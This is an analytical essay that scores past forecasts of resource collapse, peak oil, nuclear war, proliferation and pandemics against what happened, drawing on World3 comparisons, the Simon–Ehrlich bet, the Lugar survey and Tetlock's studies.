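We can now check some of the dates in the standard run. According to Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, industrial output per person starts to fall sharply in about 2015, the death rate rises from 2020, and population falls by about half a billion per decade from 2030. Output did not start to fall when projected. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) found that industrial growth had slowed, but found no turning point in the data. The death rate did rise in 2020, for the first time since 1964, but the cause was COVID-19,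 and the MIT team had deliberately left epidemics out of the model. The rate has since fallen most of the way back.

The book also said that the exact timing of events in the standard run was "not meaningful", so a ten-year delay doesn't refute it. A long enough delay would, but nobody specified how long it would have to be.

### How well the model fits the data

In Turner's 2008 comparison, which covered 1970 to 2000, the standard run fit the data better than the alternatives did. Its typical error was below 20% on every variable except the death rate. By 2000 it was within about 5% of the data for food per person and within 15% for industrial output per person. In the "stabilized world" run, one of the alternatives, population was about 25% too low.

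Turner's comparison supports a coming collapse less than it appears to. The stabilized run assumes that the world adopted strict limits on family size and industrial growth in the 1970s, so its poor fit mainly confirms that this didn't happen. The close match on total population also came from errors in the birth and death rates that cancelled out. The data could not distinguish the scenarios on remaining resources, the variable that causes the collapse. Turner's high and low estimates of the world's original energy resources implied that between 76% and 91% remained in 2000, a range that included all three runs he tested.

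*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model with newer data that ended between 2015 and 2020. The table gives the percentage by which each scenario was above or below the real figure in the last year of data.

| Variable | Standard run | Doubled resources | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −6 | −5 | −5 | −11 |
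| Death rate | 15 | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| Food per person | −15 | −14 | −12 | −10 |
| Human welfare | −4 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Ecological footprint | 15 | 19 | 18 | 13 |

Herrington counted how often each scenario fit best across ten variables, giving a point to every scenario in a tie. Comprehensive technology scored seven, doubled resources six, the standard run four and the stabilized world three. Comprehensive technology ends in a moderate decline, while doubled resources ends in a collapse from pollution. But the two scenarios barely diverge before 2020, as Herrington acknowledges, so we cannot tell from a good fit up to that year which ending to expect.

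Her figures also contain some evidence against all four scenarios. They imply that food per person was already falling in every scenario over the last five years of data, while the real figure was still rising. The changes were small, so the evidence is weak, but it concerns the turning point, which matters far more to the forecast than the decades of growth before it. The doomsday equation's close fit to total population hid a similar turning point.

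Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model by having a program vary 35 of its parameters to match about 50 years of data. This reduced the overall error by 18%, but the fit got worse for food and human welfare, and one of the new parameters is a labor force participation rate of 102%, which is impossible. The adjusted model still collapses between 2024 and 2030 because of resource depletion. When they started the search with twice the resources, the resulting model had a larger resource base and matched the data slightly better than when the search started from the standard figure. The data therefore don't establish the size of the resource base, which determines when this collapse begins.

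The dates Nebel and colleagues gave allow an early test. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* added motor vehicle production to their graph and found that it did not follow the slump in industrial output that the model implied by 2025. But vehicles are only one industry, and the period Nebel and colleagues gave has four years left. They also warned that the timing of the peak was unreliable.

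### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to pick any raw materials he expected to become scarcer, and any period longer than a year. With John Harte and John Holdren, Ehrlich picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years from 29 September 1980. The bet covered the amount of each metal that $200 would buy at the start, or $1,000 worth in total. If the same quantities cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay. Ehrlich's side could lose at most the value of the metals, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

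All five metals became cheaper. According to Our World in Data, the price of tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by around 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly. In October 1990, Simon received a check for $576.07 and a sheet of metal prices, with no note (Weeks 2014, reviewing Paul Sabin's *The Bet*).

The size of the check suggests that metal prices fell 58%, but HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight* gives a real fall of 36%, which fits the individual metals better. The difference is probably because Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars. US consumer prices rose about 58% over the decade, so a loss of $365 in 1980 dollars comes to about $576 in 1990 dollars.

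Ehrlich had chosen both the metals and the period, so he had little reason to object to the terms. But prices fell partly for reasons unrelated to whether metals were running out. *The Economist*, quoted in *Betting planet revisited* (2011), noted that commodity prices had been at a cyclical peak in the late 1970s. An agreement between governments had also kept the price of tin up, and *International perspective mineral ressources* (Wellmer and Kürsten, 1992) shows that this support lasted until the International Tin Council collapsed in 1985.

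### Replaying the bet in other decades

*Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) replayed the bet with the same five metals for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of these bets. The period of the actual bet was among his 15 worst out of 99, and his best was 1998 to 2008, when commodity prices surged. He would have won 59.5% of bets lasting 25 years.

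Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski reached a similar result in *Better lucky than good* (2022) by treating the bet as a financial contract in which Simon sold the metals short. They simulated many possible price histories, and Simon won in only 37% of them, according to *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022).

HumanProgress, a project of the libertarian Cato Institute, got the opposite result by measuring prices in hours of work. It divided the price of the metals by the hourly pay of US blue-collar workers, which has grown much faster than consumer prices.

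| Replay | How it measured the result | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Inflation-adjusted prices, 99 periods | 38.4% |
| Emmett and Grabowski | Simulated prices | 37% |
| HumanProgress | Hours of work, 110 periods | 54.2% |
| HumanProgress | Hours of work, 73 periods after dropping war years | 69.9% |

The hours of work needed to buy a metal are a good measure of its affordability but not of its scarcity, because a metal can become harder to find while wages rise faster than its price. The last row is the least convincing because it drops 37 years from the record, whereas the original contract was void only if the United States was at war on one particular day in September 1990.

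These percentages also look more precise than they are. Neighboring ten-year periods share nine of their years, so the 99 periods contain only about ten separate decades. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite looked at ten decades and found that Simon would have won five. Ten tosses of a fair coin could easily split six to four, so the replays don't show that Ehrlich had the better theory. In the replays, the winner depended heavily on the starting year.

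One such bet is therefore weak evidence about the two men's judgment. If Simon's theory implied a 70% chance that the metals would get cheaper over ten years, and Ehrlich's implied 30%, then Simon's win favors his theory by 7 to 3. All five metals fell in price, but this adds less evidence than it seems to, because metal prices tend to rise and fall together with the world economy.

The long record is better evidence, and it favors Simon on the main point. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* quotes Hannah Ritchie's finding that real prices of the five metals were not much different in 2022 from those in 1900. Mines produced more than forty times as much copper in 2022 as in 1900. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, found that copper and chromium cost more in 2024 than in 1980, while an index of 42 commodities was lower. Roughly flat prices do not fully support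 Simon's claim that materials keep getting cheaper, but they are much harder to reconcile with approaching exhaustion.

Ehrlich said the bet had been about the wrong thing. According to Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, he called metal prices "a minor point" and said he worried most about the planet's declining capacity to absorb human impacts. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet on a list of mostly environmental indicators, and Simon refused. Kirchner calls the later results on that list mixed. Simon preferred to bet on human welfare. *Truth Serum*, an article on the blog *Bet On It*, reports that he would have lost on only one of his own indicators, skin cancer rates.

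### Peak oil

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, made the most successful forecast of this kind. In 1956 he argued that oil production in any region follows a bell-shaped curve, rising while companies find new fields and falling as the fields empty. The area under the curve is all the oil the region will ever produce. He later expressed the idea as an equation:

dQ/dt = r × Q × (1 − Q/U)

In Hubbert's model, oil production peaks when half of all the oil that people will ever recover has been produced. For the United States without Alaska, he estimated that production would peak in about 1965 if the total was 150 billion barrels, and in about 1970 if it was 200 billion. Adding a third to the total therefore delayed the predicted peak by only about five years.

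US production peaked in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day. Hubbert's forecast of the date was a success, since many in the industry had expected growth to continue for much longer. But the date came from the higher of his two estimates, which he considered optimistic, and people who credit him with it usually forget this. Production at the peak was also about 17% above his curve. It then stayed close to the curve for about twenty years and fell to 5 million barrels a day by 2008.

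Companies reversed the decline in US oil output by combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, to extract shale oil that had been too expensive to reach. Output passed its 1970 record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million barrels a day in 2024. The lower 48 states have now produced more oil than Hubbert's higher estimate of the total they would ever produce. He had treated that total as fixed by geology, but it also depended on prices and technology.

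Forecasts of a peak in world oil production did worse. In 1956, Hubbert predicted a peak in about 2000, at 12.5 billion barrels a year. Output in 2000 was about 25 billion barrels and still growing. Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist who had worked with Hubbert, predicted, partly in jest, that the peak would come on Thanksgiving Day 2005, but world crude production rose from about 74 million barrels a day that year to 83 million in 2018.

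The geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère made a more careful forecast in *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998), which said that production of conventional oil would start to decline, probably within ten years. The International Energy Agency reported in 2010 that conventional crude had peaked in 2006, so on a narrow reading they were roughly right. The title was less accurate, because oil, which rose above $140 a barrel in 2008, sold for under $30 in early 2016.

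In 2005 the journalist John Tierney bet the energy banker Matthew Simmons $5,000 that oil would not average $200 a barrel in 2010, as Crossing Wall Street's *Keeping Tabs on Economic Bets* recounts. Tierney won, as oil averaged about $80. Simmons had argued in 2000 that *The Limits to Growth* was more accurate than people thought. Turner's 2014 paper cited peak oil as support for the book's standard run, at a time when US shale output was rising quickly.

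### How prices correct shortages, and where they fail

Simon argued that shortages don't last because higher prices lead people to use less of a material, look for new supplies, find substitutes and recycle. He expected these responses to leave the price lower than before the shortage. Shale oil fits this theory well. The price of oil roughly tripled between 2003 and 2008, which made the new drilling methods worth developing, and the extra supply helped to halve the price in late 2014. High tin prices also reduced demand, as food and drink companies moved from tin-plated cans to aluminum.

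World3 has no prices, which the economist Robert Solow and other early critics considered a fatal flaw. Turner argues that explicit prices were unnecessary because the MIT team had calibrated the model to how economies responded to scarcity in the past. That defense is hard to reconcile with the record on fossil fuels, which by about 1990 had proved more plentiful than the standard run assumed. Herrington notes that Jørgen Randers, one of the book's authors, came to expect that pollution would stop growth before scarcity did.

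Higher prices can take years to correct a shortage, since a new mine often takes more than ten years to open. Some materials, such as phosphorus in fertilizer, have no substitute in their main use. A high price can also end a shortage by excluding people who can't pay, which may do no harm in a tungsten shortage but may starve people in a grain shortage.

A higher price can speed up the destruction of a resource that nobody owns. If anyone may fish, a rising price for cod attracts more boats. The cod stocks off Newfoundland collapsed in the early 1990s even though cod, unlike copper, can reproduce.

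Pollution is the most serious exception, because those who cause it often don't pay for the damage. Herrington cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies, including the cost of damage that fuel prices leave out, equal 6.4% of the world's economic output. Solow expected regulation and taxes to close that gap, but they have only partly done so. The new supply that proved the peak oil forecasts wrong makes pollution worse, because people burn more oil when it is cheap. The run with doubled resources, in which growth ends in a pollution crisis, is therefore a more plausible warning today than the standard run.

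## How accurate were forecasts of nuclear war, nuclear terrorism and proliferation?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in an attack since August 1945, so forecasters who were nearly certain that an attack would happen by a date now past were wrong. Many later forecasters gave probabilities well below 50%, and we can infer much less about their accuracy from the absence of an attack. Forecasts of proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, are easier to judge because a few countries did acquire them.

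### Russell, Snow and near-certainty

In his essay *The Future of Mankind* (1950), the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen by the end of the century: humanity would die out, fall back into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or unite under a single government that held all the major weapons. None of the three had happened by the end of 2000.

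Russell gave no separate probabilities for world government and the two disasters, so we can't derive one for nuclear war. His exception for unforeseeable events could also account for almost any outcome. An article in UnHerd listed possible unforeseen events, starting with divine providence. The usual explanation for the peace is deterrence, which people had foreseen. In 1946, the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars rather than win them.

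Russell's estimates of the danger rose and fell with events. In July 1950, just after the Korean War began, The Spectator (1950) quoted him as telling an audience in Sydney that the world was "already in the initial stages of a third world war". The magazine's columnist suspected that the report had distorted Russell's words, and thought Russell's prediction that the war would last ten years was worth about as much as one from the comedian Danny Kaye.

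By 1957 Russell was calling nuclear war a matter of "statistical near-certainty", according to a lecture in *From Protest to Survival*. The idea behind such a claim is that small risks add up. If the chance of war is f each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A constant 1% annual risk of nuclear war implies a 63% chance of war over a century. Almost any constant risk becomes a near-certainty over a long enough period, so a claim that war is nearly certain means little without a date. A 95% chance of war between 1957 and 2000 would have required an annual risk of about 7%. An annual risk of 1% would have given a 35% chance over the same period.

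The lecturer, speaking about thirty years after Russell, acknowledged that the war had not come. But he thought it "scarcely likely" that the world would avoid one for another thirty years without some "dramatic resolution" of its predicament. The Cold War ended a few years later, which was arguably the resolution he had in mind.

The political scientist John Mueller, who thinks people worry too much about nuclear weapons, collected several of these forecasts in a piece for the Cato Institute. One was from the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, who in 1960 called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. Mueller leaves out Snow's condition. In his speech *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, Snow said the nuclear powers could either accept limits on their weapons, starting with a test ban, or let the arms race accelerate and spread. If they let it continue,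 he predicted, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and within ten years at most, "some of those bombs are going off".

Events fell between Snow's two alternatives. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but they continued testing underground. The combined American and Soviet stockpile roughly doubled during the 1960s, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, well within Snow's six years. It is fairer to count the forecast as a miss, since most of the developments that Snow thought would make disaster certain occurred without causing one, though a lenient judge could say that the forecast no longer applied after the partial test ban.

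Mueller also quotes the strategist Herman Kahn, who thought it "most unlikely" that the world could live with an uncontrolled arms race for several decades. This forecast is harder to score, because the superpowers did negotiate some controls.

### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and non-proliferation. The 85 who replied included former US defense secretaries, former weapons inspectors and the Nobel laureate Joseph Rotblat. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) gives their estimates for several kinds of attack, all of which we can now check.

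| Event | Within 5 years: mean (median) | Within 10 years: mean (median) | Outcome by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a nuclear explosion, anywhere | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) | No |
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) | No |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) | No, on this wording |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major portion of a city | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) | No |
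| Number of new nuclear-armed states | 1.8 (2) | 4.0 (4) | One at most |

The means for nuclear attack are much higher than the medians because a few respondents gave very high answers. Four of the 79 who answered the ten-year question were certain that an attack would come, while only one put the chance at zero. On the five-year question, 39% of respondents put the chance at 5% or less, and nine put it at 50% or more. Quoting only the means makes the typical respondent look more alarmed than he or she was. The median for chemical attack stayed at 15% between five and ten years, which is odd because the mean rose by half. Lugar's text repeats the 15% figure, but it may still be a mistake.

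Most of the attack questions are easy to resolve. North Korea's nuclear explosions in 2006, 2009 and 2013 were tests, so they don't count as the kind of attack Lugar had asked about. Nobody detonated a dirty bomb (a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material) in a city, and no biological terrorist attack killed many people.

The chemical question is harder to judge. On 21 August 2013, within the survey's ten-year period, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400. This was a major chemical attack with numerous fatalities, but Lugar had asked about a "chemical weapons terrorist attack", and most governments and investigators who assigned responsibility blamed the Syrian army. An army's attack in a civil war isn't terrorism in the survey's sense, since Lugar separately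 asked whether "terrorists" or "a government" would be more likely to carry out a nuclear attack.

The truck bombs with chlorine tanks that insurgents set off in Iraq in 2006 and 2007 are harder to classify. The attackers were terrorists in the survey's sense, and the gas made hundreds of people ill, but the explosions seem to have caused most of the deaths. These bombings probably don't count as a major chemical attack either.

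If the answer to all eight attack questions is no, the medians have an average Brier score of 0.026 for five years and 0.066 for ten, and the means have 0.045 and 0.111. Someone who gave 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, and someone who gave 0% to everything would have had a perfect score of 0. If the Ghouta attack counted as a yes on the chemical question, the medians' ten-year score would rise from 0.066 to 0.24, almost as bad as giving 50% every time.

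The medians look reasonable even if Ghouta isn't counted. The four ten-year figures imply about one attack over the decade, and none happened. If the four risks were independent, the chance of no attack was 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.6, or about one in three. Lugar noted that they weren't independent, and if they tend to occur together, a decade with no attack is even more likely. The survey therefore gives little reason to think that the typical respondent badly overestimated the danger of attack, though the four who were certain of a nuclear attack clearly did.

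Lugar also suggested a combined risk of "as much as 70%" for an attack with some weapon of mass destruction within ten years. It would be generous to count this forecast as a success. Ghouta fits his summary, which referred to an attack on "a city or other target" without mentioning terrorists, but he had based the figure mostly on answers about terrorism.

### Too many new nuclear states

The respondents' clearest error was overestimating how many countries would get the bomb. Their median forecast was two new nuclear states within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. The only possible new nuclear state is North Korea. In February 2005, while Lugar was still collecting answers, it announced that it had nuclear weapons, and it first tested one in October 2006. Respondents who believed the announcement would have counted it as an existing nuclear state.

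However we count North Korea, at least 69 of the 77 people who answered the ten-year question gave too high a number, as did at least 60 of the 63 who answered the twenty-year question, whose deadline passed in 2025. Many of these people had spent their careers working on proliferation.

Their comments suggest that this was because some of them expected other countries to follow Iran. One wrote that Iran's program would "accelerate similar efforts by Egypt, Syria, Saudi Arabia, Algeria" and others. Another expected that if Iran succeeded, "the race will be on". For someone who reasons like this, a forecast of half a dozen new nuclear states depends on Iran building a weapon first. When Iran did not build one, the forecast failed for the other countries too.

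Lugar's choice of respondents may also have affected the forecasts. He invited experts whose opinions he valued, and he had co-founded the main US program for securing Soviet weapons. None of the respondents thought their country spent too much on non-proliferation, and 79% thought it spent too little. Lugar tried to include people from both the left and the right, however, and he said the survey was not a scientific poll.

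### Garwin and Allison on nuclear terrorism

Some individual experts were much more pessimistic than Lugar's respondents. Richard Garwin, a physicist who designed the device used in the first hydrogen bomb test, told the US Congress in 2007 that he estimated a 20% chance per year of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city. The median in Lugar's survey implies about a 2% chance per year of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world.

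At a constant 20% a year, the chance of avoiding an explosion is 33% over five years, 11% over ten and 1.4% over nineteen. Garwin did not say that the rate would stay constant, so the nineteen-year figure may not be a fair test of his forecast. But nothing suggests he meant the rate to apply for only a year or two, and a rate anywhere near 20% is very hard to reconcile with the absence of any explosion since.

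The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who also answered Lugar's survey, made a less extreme forecast in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004). He judged that "on the current path", a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was "more likely than not". The decade ended in 2014 without one. "More likely than not" could mean a probability as low as 51%, so the absence of an attack may be only weak evidence against his forecast.

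Allison can also point out that his forecast was conditional on policy staying the same. Between 2010 and 2016, world leaders held four summits on nuclear security, and more than a dozen countries gave up their stocks of highly enriched uranium. Allison's subtitle called nuclear terrorism "the ultimate preventable catastrophe", so he expected such measures to help. We don't know how likely an attack would have been without them. His probability was still high compared with his colleagues' estimates. The typical respondent to Lugar's survey gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack by anyone, anywhere, over about the same period.

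### Proliferation forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The best test of nuclear forecasting skill comes from questions that Philip Tetlock put to specialists in world politics, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997. He asked them for the probability of various changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts could be checked in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

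On each occasion, the forecasters considered 21 possible nuclear powers, mostly countries. The event they forecast was an official declaration of having nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about secessions and changes of national borders. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

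Forecasters counted as proliferation experts if much of their career concerned nuclear weapons or, in 1997, if they had written on the subject. Four of the 13 forecasters qualified in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997. Nine people counted as border experts. The rest were well-educated generalists who knew about world politics, rather than members of the public.

The table gives average Brier scores. The last column shows the score of someone who always gave change a probability of zero.

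| Forecast | Experts | Generalists | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Experts did clearly better than generalists on proliferation. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article by Tetlock and colleagues, breaks down the 25-year forecasts by country. The experts' average forecast was 75% for India, 72% for North Korea and 71% for Pakistan, while the generalists' was just over 50% for each. All three countries tested nuclear weapons within the period. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested in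 1998, and North Korea in 2006.

Experts also overestimated the risk of proliferation by less than the generalists did, about 1 percentage point on average compared with 3. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time (15 of 66 forecasts), while the generalists were wrong 45% of the time (37 of 83).

Tetlock and colleagues call these figures false positive rates. The term more often means the share of non-events that forecasters wrongly predicted, and by that definition experts and generalists had almost equal rates, at about 2% each. Experts were much better at identifying the countries that did go nuclear, giving a probability above 50% in 68% of those cases, compared with 29% for generalists.

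Experts did no better than generalists at forecasting border changes. Both groups underestimated the probability of change by 2 or 3 percentage points on average. For the borders that did change within 25 years, such as those between Russia and Ukraine or Serbia and Kosovo, the experts' average forecast was 37% and the generalists' was 41%. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, whose commentary the follow-up article discusses, thinks expertise helped more with proliferation because its causes are more regular. A country needs certain technology and strong motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for these. Borders change for many local reasons, and hardly anyone knows the politics of Sudan, Quebec and Armenia equally well.

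The experts' success at spotting proliferators rests on three countries, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons under the study's definition. The experts also gave Iran a 52% chance of acquiring them, higher than the generalists did, and Iran did not build a weapon. Forecasters judged about one country a minute, on a scale that allowed only multiples of 10%. The researchers told them to answer zero if they thought a probability was closer to 0% than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero.

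Proliferation experts did well here but very badly in Lugar's survey. The experts' 25-year forecasts for all 23 countries and groups add up to 3.8 new nuclear powers, and the generalists' to 4.0, compared with the actual three. For the 20 that did not go nuclear, the experts' total is only 1.6. Lugar's respondents, surveyed after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, expected six more nuclear powers within twenty years.

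One possible explanation is that Tetlock asked about each country separately, which makes people consider whether Egypt or Saudi Arabia is likely to build a bomb, while Lugar asked for a total. People were also more worried by 2005, after the September 11 attacks and the discovery that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology. But high totals were not new. In 1963 President Kennedy said there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, more than the nine that exist today.

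### What a nuclear war would have done to the scores

In 1997 Tetlock also asked the 34 forecasters how likely someone was to use a nuclear weapon in combat, not just as a warning shot. Their forecasts covered periods of up to a century, unlike those Lugar collected.

| Period from 1997 | Experts, average | Generalists, average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
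| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon by 2022, so the experts scored better on the periods that have ended. With only eleven experts, though, the gap between 11% and 18% could easily be due to chance. The probability scale also makes the shorter forecasts look more exact than they were. Nobody could answer 5%, so an average of 5% among the experts probably means about half chose 0% and half chose 10%.

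People who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher probabilities of war, and so scored worse. They may still have been right about deterrence. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, we have only one run of history and can't tell whether the true annual risk was 5% or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the world would have a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear war.

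The researchers therefore recalculated the scores (lower is better) as if a war had happened. A war before 2007 would have made both the 10-year and 25-year forecasts wrong, while a later war would have affected only the 25-year ones.

| Outcome | Brier: experts | Brier: generalists | Log: experts | Log: generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war by 2022 (actual) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
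| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

The generalists would have scored better than the experts in either hypothetical war. On the log score, an early war would have left the experts behind the generalists by nearly five times as much as peace put them ahead. The exact size of that deficit depends partly on the researchers' decision to count every answer of 0% as 1%, because the log score would otherwise be infinite if war broke out. An expert who meant 4% but had to round down to 0% would therefore take a larger penalty than a 4% forecast deserved.

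The experts scored better than the generalists on nuclear war because they gave it a lower probability and it did not happen. Both groups had thought it fairly likely that there would be no war, but a war would have reversed their ranking. Rankings that depend so heavily on one outcome call for caution.

The experts' proliferation scores were more robust. When the researchers scored the forecasts as if Iran had built a weapon, the experts' advantage over the generalists grew slightly, because the experts had given Iran a higher probability. When the researchers assumed a wider arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also acquired nuclear weapons, the advantage shrank but did not disappear.

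The forecasts for 2047 and 2097 are still open, and a good record so far doesn't help us choose between the groups because their answers are so similar. The experts' averages imply that the danger rises. They put the chance of nuclear use at 11% over 25 years and 29% over 50, which implies a chance of about 20% between 2022 and 2047 if there was no use before 2022. The same calculation gives 15% for the generalists, so the experts were less worried than the generalists about the first 25 years but more worried about the next 25.

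### Current estimates for 2045

The largest recent survey produced less pessimistic forecasts, although they were for a much larger event. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked experts for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The experts had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree.

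| Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 110 nuclear experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| 401 members of the US public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Experts who gave higher estimates pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those who gave lower estimates stressed that deterrence had worked since 1945, and some added that killing 10 million people would probably require attacks on several large cities. The experts thought a clash between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across five possible conflicts: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, India and Pakistan, the Korean Peninsula, and Israel and Iran.

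Ten million deaths would be about 0.1% of humanity, far below the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. In the 2022 XPT, superforecasters gave a 1.8% probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10% of humanity by 2050, according to Williams and colleagues, and the twelve nuclear specialists gave 3.4%. The 2022 superforecasters therefore thought this event was more likely than the 2024 superforecasters thought 10 million deaths were, although it would be about eighty times deadlier. The five extra years covered by the XPT forecast can't account for the difference. The groups differed, and the XPT began four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, but the mismatch suggests that these medians aren't reliable to within a factor of two.

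Experts now worry much less about nuclear terrorism than they did at the time of Lugar's survey, when 79% of respondents thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out a nuclear attack. In the 2024 survey, the median expert gave a 1% chance that any non-state group would even acquire a nuclear weapon by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 0.3%. Experts gave a 1% chance that a country would deliberately detonate a nuclear weapon outside a test by 2030, and a 1.3% chance that a country would launch one because it wrongly believed it was under attack. Lugar's respondents gave a median 10% chance of any nuclear attack within five years.

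In January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock four seconds closer to midnight. Its announcement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), cited military operations in three regions where nuclear weapons raised the risk of escalation. Nobody can score the clock's accuracy because it gives no probability or deadline.

We should learn more from the 2024 survey's questions about events by 2030 than from its question about 2045, because some of the events are fairly likely. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan, and the median superforecaster gave 19%. The experts thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The experts gave a 25% chance that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons, and the superforecasters gave 30%. The two groups disagreed more, in relative terms, about whether fighting between Russia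 and a NATO country other than the United States would kill over 500 people in a year. The experts gave that a 10% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 5.5%.

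## How accurate were forecasts of pandemics and biological attacks?

People who said before 2020 that another pandemic would come were right, but few gave a date or a probability, and the historical record alone made one likely. Forecasts of how many people a particular outbreak would infect or kill have been much less accurate. Most well-known forecasts were far too high, but in early 2020 most experts expected far fewer deaths from COVID-19 than occurred. Deliberate biological attacks have killed very few people in recent decades, and the outcome of the best-known bet on the subject depends on where COVID-19 came from.

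### Warnings that a pandemic would come

Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968, 1977 and 2009. Five in about a century is a rate of roughly 5% a year, which implies a 40% chance of at least one in any ten years and a 92% chance in fifty. Predicting that there would be another therefore took no special knowledge, and a forecast was useful only if it also specified the pandemic's timing, size or cause.

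| Warning | What it forecast | Compared with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Council, 2008 | If a pandemic emerged by 2025, it would probably start in a densely populated area where people live close to animals, such as parts of China | Right about the period and the country; no probability |
| UK National Risk Register, 2015 | Between a 1 in 20 and a 1 in 2 chance of an influenza pandemic within five years | A pandemic came in time, but it was not influenza |
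| Nita Madhav and colleagues, in *Disease Control Priorities*, 2017 | 1% chance a year of an influenza pandemic that kills about 6 million people or more | Larger than that, but not influenza |
| Bill Gates, 2017 | A "reasonable probability", within 10 to 15 years, of an outbreak that could kill over 30 million people in less than a year | Came within three years; killed about 10 million in its worst year |
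| Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, 2019 | A "very real threat" of a respiratory pandemic that kills 50 to 80 million people | Much smaller; no date or probability |

COVID-19 only partly confirms these warnings. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2% of humanity. A global catastrophe, meaning the death of 10% of humanity, would kill about fifty times as many people. Gates's forecast runs until at least 2027, so an outbreak of the size he described could still happen within that period.

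The British register correctly forecast when a pandemic would occur, but not which disease would cause it. Its 2017 edition had a separate entry for new infectious diseases, the category that includes COVID-19, and gave a possible death toll of up to 100 people in Britain for an outbreak of one. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000. The government had prepared mainly for influenza.

If we ignore the difference between influenza and a coronavirus, Madhav's 1% annual risk gave a 3% chance of such a pandemic within three years, and the 5% annual base rate for pandemics of any size would have given 14%. The arrival of COVID-19 therefore favors the higher rate by nearly five to one. Three years without a pandemic would have favored the lower rate by only 1.13 to 1.

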